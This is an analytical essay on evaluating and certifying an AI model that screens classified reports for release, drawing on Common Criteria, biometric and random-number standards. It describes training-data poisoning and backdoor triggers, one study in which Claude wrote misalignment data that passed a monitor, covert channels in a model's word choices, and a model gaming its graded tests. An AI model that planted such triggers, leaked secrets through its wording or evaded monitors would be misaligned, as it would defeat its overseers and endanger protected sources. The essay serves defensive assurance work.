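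Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, whereas many servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a Linux process that runs an x86 program from start to finish. Proving properties of the compiled program removes the compiler from the TCB, but the models of the processor and of Linux remain in it, as *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out.

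Keles also wants people to name the property they proved instead of calling software "formally verified." In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly argue from their work at a verification company that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. For a release system, deciding what to prove was already the difficult part.

### The judgement that no wrapper can replace

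Suppose formally verified code checks every text the model proposes to release against a condition C. If C captured exactly what is secret, the code could make the decision without the model's judgement. Otherwise, some texts containing protected material will satisfy C, and only the model can stop their release. The model is then part of the trusted computing base (TCB), however good the proofs about the surrounding code.

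Adding another model as a monitor does not avoid this. For each protected report, at least one of the two models has to be right, so both are in the TCB. Together they may well make fewer mistakes than one model alone, but showing that requires evidence about how both behave.

Another option is to have authors make the judgement. If they label each paragraph with its classification, ordinary code can remove everything marked Secret. The organisation then relies on the labels, and an author may not notice that two harmless-looking paragraphs together identify a source.

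Better mathematics may not help much either. Keles argues that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there is no formula. Judging whether a paragraph would reveal a source is like judging whether a seat is comfortable, but a mistake has much worse consequences.

### A capable model as the trusted party

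One proposal accepts the model's judgement and controls the conditions under which the model works. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model could act as an intermediary that two parties both trust with their secrets. In their simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Cryptography already solves that problem, but it does not solve problems whose inputs are ordinary prose.

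Shumailov and colleagues call this arrangement a trusted capable model environment and set three conditions:

- The model is stateless, so nothing from one task remains for the next.
- The system fixes where information may flow, and users can verify that it is running the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- The model is trustworthy and capable enough for the task.

A release system can meet the condition on state by freezing the weights and clearing the memory after each report. Verification is also feasible. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working version built inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a record of what they ran. Signing added less than 0.2% to the running time. The signature proves which weights produced an answer, but not that the answer was right.

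Limiting the model's output works less well for release decisions. In another of the 2025 paper's examples, a regulator asks whether a company mishandles private data, and the model may answer only "YES" or "NO". A wrong answer reveals very little about the company's files. A release model's answer may be just as short, but "release" discloses the whole report. Security then depends on the model being trustworthy and capable. The proposal assumes that it is, but an evaluation would have to establish this.

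Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees heuristic and doubt that anyone can fully prove them, because human language is too imprecise to turn every task into a mathematical function. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model of the time, on whether colourings of a thousand small graphs followed the rules, and it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is now of little use. The model did better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking one itself, which is a more lasting observation. Where a rule is exact, it makes sense to have a model write the checker and then prove the checker correct.

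The proposal is more convincing as an alternative to human reviewers, who can't be proved secure either. If reviewers miss 2% of protected reports and a model misses 1%, choosing reviewers because the model lacks a proof would double the leaks. But making this argument requires measured failure rates for both.

Duddu and He took early measurements on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained the models to resist attacks and added a monitor that sent leaking answers to be rewritten. Under attack, between about half and all of the answers revealed sensitive items without these defences, compared with 0 to 4% with them. The monitor took 8.6 seconds per answer, so checking 1,000 reports would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. If the worst rate carried over to the example system, it would release four protected reports every day.

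The experiment also made an important part of the release problem easier, because a separate tool had already listed the names and other sensitive items in each document, whereas a release model has to work out for itself what is sensitive. Duddu and He also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor and as the judge that counted paraphrased leaks, so the judge could easily have missed the same hints as the monitor.

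## Fixing what is evaluated: randomness, training history and updates

If an organisation lets a release model pass free text, the model is part of the trusted computing base and must be evaluated. Patel explains that a Common Criteria certificate covers only one version of a product, in one configuration, checked against the requirements in its security target. It does not extend to the next version, and it stops applying when an operator changes the evaluated settings. The developer of the example system therefore has to define exactly what the laboratory will test.

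The weights are only part of this definition, since the same weights can lead to different decisions in different surroundings. The developer has to fix all of the following:

- **Weights:** every file of them, including any small add-on files from later training.
- **Numerical precision:** the number of bits for each number. Developers often round weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory, which can tip a close decision.
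- **Serving software:** the program that loads the weights, groups incoming requests and runs the arithmetic, with all its libraries.
- **Hardware:** the type of processor and its drivers.
- **Prompt:** the written instructions that the model receives with each report.
- **Sampling settings:** the rules by which the software picks each word from the model's probabilities.
- **Retrieved data:** anything the system looks up and adds to the prompt, such as a list of current code names.

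The developer can compute a cryptographic hash of each file and sign the list of hashes. This would prevent a problem Patel has seen repeatedly across vendors, in which the documents give a version number but nobody can connect it to the software delivered for testing. Retrieved data is the hardest item to hold constant, because a list of code names is useful only if somebody keeps updating it.

### Why the same report can get two decisions

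Random sampling is the most obvious cause of variation and the easiest to remove. For each possible next word i, the model computes a score zᵢ. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and "withhold" scores 4 while "release" scores 2. At T = 1, the probability of release is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. An insider who submitted the same report ten times would have about a 72% chance of getting it out at least once. At T = 0.5, the probability falls to about 2% per attempt. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the answer with the highest score, so it withholds the report.

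On most servers, rounding can change the output between runs even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable. Computers store most of a neural model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

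A model computes sums with thousands of terms. The graphics processor divides each sum among its cores and then combines the partial results. Servers process several requests together in a batch, which grows when the server is busy, and how the software divides the sums often depends on the batch size. The same report can therefore get slightly different scores at nine in the morning and at midnight. This usually makes no difference, but if two words have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

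Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying outputs for the same input to changes in the batch, because the operations that run a language model almost always return identical bits when the whole batch is identical. The paper rejects the explanation many engineers had given, that outputs vary because cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

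Mixture-of-experts models can have a more worrying kind of dependence. They pass each word through only a few of their components, called experts, and each expert has limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider really ran, points out that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. In the example system, the contents of one Secret report could then affect the released version of another. The developer would have to account for this covert channel, though it would probably be very narrow.

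### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

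Both are true, so the choice between them had no consequences. A release model that rewrites a report could similarly name either a source's city or the district.

The company fixed this by replacing the operations that add up long sums with versions that divide each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. To measure the slowdown, the company had a smaller model produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one graphics processor. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version, which is about 60% longer than with the ordinary software.

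SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the approach in the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its rival vLLM has a similar mode. Researchers have since looked for methods that reduce speed less. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of an entire batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower operations. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary operations and pads batches to a fixed shape. AI now writes some of this low-level code, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) accepts such code only if its results do not change with the batch.

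Besides batch size, a server may vary whether it splits a long report into chunks or reuses stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole system. With the configuration fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state must get bit-for-bit identical scores and the same tokens at every position that both reach.

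The production modes did not always meet this definition. Qin and colleagues tested two setups of vLLM's repeatable mode and two of SGLang's. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups matched in every comparison, but the fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons of one kind. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. The tests compared raw scores, so many of these mismatches would not have changed the output text.

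Vosti, the serving program that Qin and colleagues built, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has machine-checked proofs that scheduling and stored results cannot alter the scores, assuming the compiler for the graphics processor is correct. It is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

The example system could probably avoid most of this difficulty, because repeatability is a burden mainly for services with many users at once. The system handles 1,000 reports a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, so it could process them one at a time, with fixed-size chunks and no stored results.

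### What repeatable output is worth

A laboratory can rerun a repeatable test and get the same result, which helps when a vendor disputes a failure. If a report leaks, investigators can replay the decision. When the developer changes something, any difference in the output must come from that change.

None of this makes the model open to analysis. Qin and colleagues note that their definition does not require correct output. Repeatable output can also be unpredictable. A cryptographic hash function always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can tell what a new input will give without running the function. A release model is far less erratic, but a tester who has seen it withhold one report a thousand times has learned only how it treats that exact text. It may treat a version with one reworded sentence differently.

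Repeatability can hide a weakness, because at temperature zero the model withholds a report every time whether its probability of withholding it is 51% or 99.9%. Testers should therefore record the probabilities as well as the decisions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to all deterministic inference and treats variability as essential to these models' reasoning. That is a fair reason to study the probabilities during testing, but a poor one for letting chance decide whether a secret is released.

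### What replaces source code

Fixing the finished model does not show how it was produced. The Department of Defense required continuous protection of trusted mechanisms against tampering and unauthorised changes, which affects the whole life of a system. At class A1, the Orange Book requires the developer to keep the formal model, specifications, source code, running code and tests under configuration management, a system that records and controls every change. The developer also needs tools that build a new version from the source and compare it with the old one, to confirm that only the intended changes were made. Trusted distribution, the set of controls on delivery, must also let customers check their copy against the master.

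At EAL6 and EAL7, the Common Criteria's controls also cover development tools, which can add code to a program that is not in its source. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could insert a back door into a login program whose source code was clean.

Training data and training runs do much of what source code and compilers do for conventional software. The table below lists the closest counterparts.

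| Rule for ordinary software | Counterpart for a release model | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Control every version of the source code | Keep every training document, its origin and its place in the training order | Feasible for the organisation's own data, but rarely for a purchased base model |
| Control the compiler and other tools | Control the training software, the data filters and any model that wrote or labelled training data | Feasible, but those models raise the same questions as the release model |
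| Rebuild the product from its source | Repeat the training run and compare the weights | Requires bit-for-bit repeatable training and a second payment for the computing |
| Confirm that an update made only the intended changes | Compare the old and new weights | Shows which numbers changed, but not what the change does |
| Check the delivered copy against the master | Compare hashes | Works as well as for any other file |

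The purchased base model is likely to be the weakest point. An organisation can vet a few thousand labelled reports of its own, but the supplier may have trained the base model on trillions of tokens from the public web and may not disclose which ones. Training a model only on vetted documents would solve this, though the model would probably be much worse at reading reports.

The other serious gap is in comparing an updated model with the version before it. An evaluator can read 200 changed lines of code and argue that they affect only one module, but retraining may slightly shift all 8 billion of a model's weights. Some training methods leave the original weights alone and put the changes in a small add-on file, but nobody can read that file the way they would read code.

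Even an exact repeat of the training run would prove only that these weights came from these data, so the organisation would still have to know that the data were harmless.

### Why screening the data is not enough

An attacker who can add documents to the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a release model, the trigger could be an unusual phrase that makes the model release any report containing it. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor, since none of the test reports would contain the phrase.

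Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

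Gibberish is a harmless symptom, which the researchers chose because it is easy to measure. They also trained existing models to refuse harmful requests, and planted a trigger that made them comply. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Such a trigger is worryingly similar to one that would change a model's release decision from "withhold" to "release".

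Given these numbers, checking by hand looks hopeless. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if an average document has 1,000 tokens. A random sample of a million documents would contain, on average, about one of the 250 poisoned documents, and there is a 38% chance that it would contain none. Reading that sample at a minute per document would take more than nine working years.

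Automatic screening can cover everything, but it catches only what it can recognise. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data intended to make a small research model misaligned, so that it would pursue ends its developers did not want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences as well. An intelligence service trying to poison a release model might not have such access, but it would be more patient than most attackers.

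Adding clean training data can activate a backdoor hidden in other training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list had included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that did not.

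Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let t be 1 when the task is a list of numbers and g be 1 when the trigger is present, and suppose the model learns the strength of the hidden trait as a·t + b·g. In the poisoned examples t and g are both 1, so the data show only that a + b = 1, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. An ordinary question that mentions the trigger name, Michael, is a different task, so the trait does not appear. The clean examples have t = 1, g = 0 and no trait, which forces a towards 0 and b towards 1, so the name alone then produces the trait.

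The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. In one set of training examples, a model gamed the tests it was graded on, under a prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the figure was 15.7%. The models were small and the data were specially constructed, so the size of the effect in a real release model is unknown. But an auditor who checked each batch of data separately, or trained a test model only on the suspicious files, could have missed the problem. This is a problem for the scheme of Anisetti and colleagues, in which training data can be certified separately.

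The models that write training data need control too. In research published by Anthropic, a model that preferred owls passed the preference on through sequences of numbers, but only to models built on the same base. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a study of Google's Gemini, reports small sets of prompts where removing the examples did not eliminate an unwanted behaviour, but having a different model write the answers to the same prompts did. For configuration management, which model wrote an example may matter as much as the example's text.

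Screening is still worthwhile because it stops careless attacks and ordinary mistakes, but it cannot support a claim that the model has no backdoor. Testing the finished model cannot fully support that claim either, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test of a model's behaviour. An organisation can still limit who can add data, record where everything came from, and judge the complete mixture instead of its parts.

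### What an update does to the evidence

With ordinary software, a developer can often show that a change to one module does not affect the others. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement rely on this when they divide changes into minor and major. For a minor change, the developer submits an impact analysis and keeps the certificate, but a major change requires re-evaluation.

Every retraining should count as a major change, since any weight may affect any decision. Suppose the old and new versions of the example model each miss 20 of 10,000 protected test reports. The false release rate is still 0.2%, but the new version may miss 20 entirely different reports. If so, reviewers who had learned to check for the kinds of report the old version missed could be checking for the wrong kinds.

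Clarke and colleagues' result also suggests that an update can be unsafe even if the new data are clean. They mixed all their data into one training run, and a developer who adds a year of clean reports to the old collection and retrains from the start would be doing much the same. They did not show that later training on clean data would activate a dormant backdoor, and Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened the backdoors they had planted.

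The following division for the example system is a judgement, and a cautious official might be stricter.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Login page outside the evaluated boundary | Nothing in the release decision | A written analysis of the change |
| Processor, driver or serving software | Rounding, and so any close decision | The usual checks on new code, and a comparison of scores on stored reports, with all tests of the model if any differ |
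| Precision, prompt or sampling settings | Any decision | All tests of the model |
| Retrieved list of code names | Any decision the list informs | All tests of the model, unless the evaluation already covered changes of this kind |
| Retraining | Any decision, with the possibility of a new backdoor | Full re-evaluation, including the training records |
| New kinds of report at the site | Nothing in the product, but the old tests no longer represent the work | Tests on current reports |

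According to Patel, a Common Criteria evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the developer retrained the model every quarter and each full re-evaluation took nine months, the certified model would be three versions out of date by the time its certificate was issued.

The Orange Book's administrators had a similar problem with operating systems. From the late 1980s, their Rating Maintenance Phase let specially trained vendor employees analyse each change, so that a new version could keep its rating without a full evaluation. At first it applied only up to class B1, where the evidence was simpler. A 2023 ISO/IEC specification allows a laboratory to evaluate the developer's process for issuing patches along with the product. Anisetti and colleagues want machine learning certification to go further by following a model through every change and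 steering its development.

Medical regulation offers a more concrete precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-based device submit a plan of future changes, with the tests that each new version must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can release new versions without applying again, as long as they stay within it.

A plan for the example system might allow quarterly retraining on new labelled reports, with the same base model and training software. The laboratory would keep a secret set of test reports, large enough to support the claimed failure rate, and the old version would stay in service until the new one passed. The laboratory would have to replace these reports regularly, because even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information about them. Such a plan protects better against accidental failures than against sabotage, since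 a backdoored version would pass the tests as easily as a clean one.

The organisation could also freeze the weights for several years. The certificate would remain valid, but new operations would bring new code names and subjects, and the false release rate could rise even though the model had not changed. An accrediting official who accepts a frozen model would therefore still need regular tests on recent reports.

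## Stating a claim that can be tested

Before a laboratory can test the example model, the developer must state what the model is supposed to do, in a form that a test could show to be false. Patel explains that most claims in a Common Criteria evaluation are lists. For example, a vendor might claim that a network device supports twelve cipher suites, which are named combinations of encryption methods. The evaluator offers them to the device one at a time, and if it accepts only nine, the claim is false. A model that learned its behaviour from data has no such list, so Patel concludes that it is unclear what to assert in a security functional requirement for a classifier.

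"The model releases no protected material" is a poor choice of claim. One leaked report would refute it, no number of tests could confirm it, and it is almost certainly false of any current model. The developer could instead make a claim defined by a list, such as "the model withholds every report that contains one of these 5,000 code names", but ordinary code can do that without a model.

That leaves a claim about how often the model fails. Security evaluators have accepted measurements for covert channels, biometric unlocking and random number generators, and each case offers something to copy.

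### Limits on covert channels

The Department of Defense's Orange Book includes a guideline on how fast a covert channel may leak. The department did not expect developers to close every channel, because slowing a channel down often slows the system for legitimate users too. It considered more than 100 bits per second high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it thought it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could display it. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the trusted computing base should also be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can detect and respond to a significant leak.

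Suppose the example model rewrites every report and can choose between two equally good wordings at 80 places in each. A model with hostile weights could use these choices to send 80 bits per report. The table compares this with two of the narrower designs described earlier.

| What the model controls | Bits per day | Bits per second | Result under the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold, for 1,000 reports | 1,000 | 0.012 | Acceptable in most settings |
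| A 17-bit form, for 300 reports | 5,100 | 0.059 | Acceptable in most settings |
| 80 bits of free wording, for 1,000 reports | 80,000 | 0.93 | Acceptable in most settings, but auditable |

The last result looks far too generous. At eight bits per character, 80,000 bits a day is 10,000 characters, or roughly 600,000 words a year. An audit would not help much, because a log of the released reports would show only ordinary synonyms.

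The guideline is a poor fit for documents in general because it limits the rate of a leak, and a valuable secret can be a single bit, such as whether an attack will go ahead tomorrow. Even the slowest channel in the table could send that bit in under a minute and a half.

The limits also apply only to covert channels. The system is meant to release the 900 harmless reports, and if they average 3,000 characters each, it openly passes 250 bits per second, well above the rate that the department called high. A report that names an informant, if released by mistake, would leave by the same route in plain text, so limiting covert channels would not prevent a false release.

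The guideline is still a useful precedent because even the strictest criteria allowed a leak of known size when the alternative was a system too slow to use. The Common Criteria's catalogue has a matching requirement, FDP_IFF.3, in which the developer fills in a maximum capacity for each kind of illicit flow. The developer of the example system could use it to limit the free choice of wording, if ordinary code enforced the limit.

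### Error rates in biometric unlocking

Fingerprint and face readers have more in common with a release model because they also make a yes-or-no decision about input that is never exactly the same twice, and they sometimes wrongly accept or wrongly reject it. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) applies the Common Criteria to their recognition performance. StandICT.eu, a website that tracks standards, lists a replacement as under development.

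The Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), a group of certification bodies, laboratories, vendors and academics, writes detailed rules for phones and similar devices. Its *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) is a draft that extends the protection profile for mobile devices. The draft's central requirement has blanks for the developer to fill in, with limits on two error rates. The false accept rate, the share of impostors the device lets in, can be at most 0.01%, and the false reject rate, the share of rightful users it turns away, at most 5%. According to BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document* (2026), the draft was open for comment until 7 February 2026, and its main changes concern attacks with fake fingers, faces and the like.

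The device passes only if the upper confidence bound on each error rate, at a confidence level of at least 80%, is no higher than the claimed rate. For example, if a device rejects all 100 impostors in a test, its measured rate of accepting impostors is zero, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

In its 2022 instructions for evaluators, BIO-iTC calculated how large a test a fingerprint reader needs. To claim a false accept rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence, the developer must run 30,000 impostor transactions without an error. A transaction is one person's full run of up to five tries. Software can compare each person's recorded fingerprints with everyone else's stored ones, so 174 people give 174 × 173 = 30,102 transactions. If the developer makes the claim about single tries instead, 78 people are enough, since 78 × 77 × 5 = 30,030. The developer can claim a false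 reject rate of 5% at 80% confidence if no more than five of the 174 people fail to unlock their own device.

This shortcut would not work well for a release model. A laboratory could insert each of 174 secrets into each of 174 reports, but a secret pasted into an unrelated report would probably stand out more than one its author wrote there. The roughly 30,000 resulting reports would also contain only 174 different secrets, so they would reveal little about how the model treats a new one.

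A laboratory also should not copy the division of work in BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021), which tells evaluators to rely solely on the developer's own performance report for the error rates. BIO-iTC justifies this by assuming that nobody uses the unlocking function for security-sensitive services and that the device limits consecutive failed attempts. It leaves payments and online banking to a separate module at a higher assurance level. Releasing a report from a Secret network is at least as sensitive as a bank transfer, so a laboratory should test a release model itself, on reports that the developer has never seen.

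The example system could meet the other assumption by limiting how often an author may resubmit a withheld report. Without such a limit, a low error rate gives little protection. If each new wording of a protected report had an independent 0.1% chance of release, an insider who tried 100 wordings would succeed about 10% of the time.

BIO-iTC's rules for the performance report are worth copying. The developer must describe how it chose the test subjects, including their ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, and log every interaction with the device. It may discard a sample only under documented criteria, and it must report how many it discarded. A developer testing a release model would be tempted to drop "ambiguous" test reports, which are probably the ones the model gets wrong most often.

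BIO-iTC also sets separate limits for mistakes and for attacks. The 0.01% limit applies to impostors who present their own finger. The 2026 draft allows the device to accept up to 15% of fake fingers and other artificial copies at the lowest level of protection and 7% at higher levels, and developers may claim no protection at all. The gap between 0.01% and 15% is a reason not to use a release model's error rate on ordinary reports to predict its error rate on reports deliberately worded to get past it.

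### Entropy in random number generators

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, but nobody can check this by examining keys one at a time, so evaluators ask for a numerical measure of unpredictability. The US standard SP 800-90B, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses min-entropy, defined as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most likely output. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, while a bit that is 1 in 51% of cases has a min-entropy of 0.97.

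According to Patel, a developer has to provide an account of where the randomness physically comes from, health tests that monitor the source during use, and raw output from which to estimate the min-entropy. NIST requires at least a million consecutive samples, plus 1,000 samples after each of 1,000 restarts. Unless the developer can justify treating the samples as independent, the laboratory applies ten estimators. The final rating may not exceed the lowest of their results or the developer's own estimate, whichever is lower.

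Germany's Federal Office for Information Security asks for more in its rules AIS 20 and AIS 31. The 2011 edition also requires an average of more than 0.997 bits of entropy per output bit, by a slightly different measure. But for a physical source, the developer must also supply a stochastic model. This model describes mathematically the probability distributions the raw output could have, and it must be justified by how the source works. Measurements are then needed only to estimate the model's unknown parameters.

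The German office wants this model because tests of the output alone cannot establish entropy. Suppose a chip picks a 20-bit starting number and uses a good cipher to stretch it into a million bits. The output will pass the usual statistical tests, but it contains only 20 bits of entropy, so an attacker who knows the design has about a million starting numbers to try.

Suppose another chip produces a million bits, of which 51% are ones. If the physics of the source gives good reason to believe that the bits are independent, the min-entropy is about 0.97 per bit. Without that reason, the same data are compatible with almost no entropy.

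A developer cannot supply a comparable model of how billions of weights lead to a release decision, but it can supply a model of the reports themselves. A measured failure rate predicts future failures only if future reports resemble the test reports. The developer can state this assumption and defend it, for example by showing that the test reports are a random sample of last year's traffic and that subjects and authors change slowly. The assumption no longer holds once an opponent chooses the wording of the reports.

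NIST's practice of taking the lowest estimate would also be useful. Suppose 97% of protected reports are in English and the rest are in a second language, and the example model releases 0.04% of the English reports and 2% of the others. The overall rate is just under 0.1%, despite a serious weakness in the second language. Requiring the claim to hold for each language separately would make that weakness visible.

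Health tests also carry over to the release model. For a source rated at one bit per sample, NIST's simplest test raises an alarm after 21 identical samples in a row, if the developer accepts a false alarm about once in a million samples. Similarly, ordinary code could submit ten reports with invented secrets to the model every day and block any that it released. If a fault raised the false release rate to 30%, the chance that all ten were withheld would be only about 3%. Such tests catch breakdowns but not gradual decline, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could go unnoticed for years.

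Patel also reports practical problems with this kind of evidence. The noise source is often inside a licensed chip that the vendor cannot document and the supplier refuses to. Some devices cannot store as many samples as the assessment requires, so evaluators write scripts to move the data off in pieces. On a virtual machine, the people being evaluated may not know where the randomness comes from. A developer who builds a release model on a purchased base model is in much the same position.

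### Protection profiles for AI

Common Criteria specialists have begun to write requirements for AI products. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular protection profile for systems based on machine learning. The profile is "agnostic" because it is not tied to one kind of model. The source is the programme entry for a talk on 1 October at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome.

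The presenters say that current evaluations concentrate on exploiting the model itself. They instead propose conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, directed at the assets specific to an AI system. They take the definition of those assets from prEN 18282, a draft cybersecurity standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support the EU's AI Act.

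This approach would help with part of the example system. An attacker who can replace the weights or edit the list of code names does not need to fool the model, and laboratories have long tested protections against such tampering. But a system whose weights are perfectly protected can still release an informant's name. As described, the profile covers protecting AI systems from attackers, so it does not appear to address Patel's question about what a classifier's requirement should state.

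prEN 18282 may not apply to the example system. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, an exemption that probably covers a release model on a Secret network. The developer could still follow the standard voluntarily.

### A requirement for the example system

BIO-iTC's requirement is the best template available because it combines an error rate, a confidence level and a limit on the opposite error. The following draft adapts it to the example system, using illustrative figures.

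1. The release model shall have a false release rate of at most 0.1%, at the upper 95% confidence bound.
2. The release model shall withhold at most 5% of reports that contain no protected material, at the same confidence.
3. Both limits shall hold for the kinds of report listed in the security target, and separately for each language and each category of protected material.
4. A report contains protected material if at least two of three independent reviewers, using the site's classification guide, mark such material in it.
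5. All versions of a report count as one case, which fails if protected material leaves in any of them. After three versions, the system shall refer the report to a person.
6. For each report that it withholds, the release model shall mark a passage that justifies the decision.
7. The claim applies only to the configuration identified by the signed list of hashes.

To support the first clause, the laboratory would need about 3,000 protected reports with no false release among them. The site produces that many in 30 days. The third clause would require 3,000 reports for each of five categories of material, and some categories may be rare. Testing only the average across categories could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

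The second clause stops the developer from passing the test with a model that withholds everything. At 5%, the model would withhold 45 harmless reports a day, which one reviewer could recheck in seven and a half hours.

The fourth clause is the weakest part of the draft. The organisation has no exact definition of protected material, so the draft uses a procedure instead. If all three reviewers miss that two harmless-looking paragraphs together identify a source, the test will count the report as harmless and its release as correct. The measured rate is therefore how often the model disagrees with careful reviewers, and it cannot reveal a mistake that they share with the model. Reviewers with more time, and with knowledge of the sources, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

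The sixth clause comes from Patel's observation that a refusal counts as a pass only if the product refused for the right reason. A model might withhold a test report because it is long or badly formatted, and then release the same secret in a short, well-formatted one. The evaluator can check the passage the model marks, but this is imperfect evidence because the model could mark a plausible passage that had no influence on its decision.

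Hidden messages in the wording and deliberate attacks each need their own requirements. FDP_IFF.3 could limit hidden messages. Resistance to deliberate attack needs a separate claim, as it does for fingerprint readers.

The draft would fit a lower assurance level with added components better than EAL6 or EAL7, which require formal proofs. The developer could express the false release rate mathematically, as a probability over a defined population of reports, but nobody can currently prove such a rate for a large neural model reading free text.

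### An absolute limit or the reviewers' own record

The 0.1% figure is a choice. An official could reasonably ask instead that the model be no worse than the people it replaces, since the organisation already accepts their mistakes. If they miss 2% of protected reports, as before, a model that missed 0.5% would fail the drafted requirement but prevent three leaks every two days. Waiting for a model that met the 0.1% requirement would allow about 45 avoidable leaks a month.

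An absolute limit is also hard to justify from first principles, and the precedents in BIO-iTC's notes on choosing a false accept rate vary widely. One ISO/IEC guide suggests 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% for basic, medium and high assurance. NIST asks for a closely related error rate of 0.1% or lower, and several phone makers specify less than 0.002% for fingerprints. To support a claim of 0.0001% for the example model, the laboratory would need to test three million protected reports without a false release, and the site would take 82 years to produce that many.

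The human standard depends on a number that few organisations are likely to have measured. Having reviewers read 3,000 protected test reports at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, and the result would depend on how the organisation ran the test. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading reports is a different task, so these figures do not apply directly, but reviewers would probably do better on a test set of protected reports than in their daily work. A fair measurement would mix the test reports into the reviewers' normal work without telling them.

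Equal failure rates may not mean equal risk either. Different reviewers tend to overlook different things, so a secret that gets past one may not get past another. A model that misreads one kind of report does so every time, and an insider who discovers this can exploit it until somebody notices. The model may also make mistakes that no reviewer would, such as releasing an informant's full name because the sentence around it is unusual. A comparison that counts every leak equally would miss these differences.

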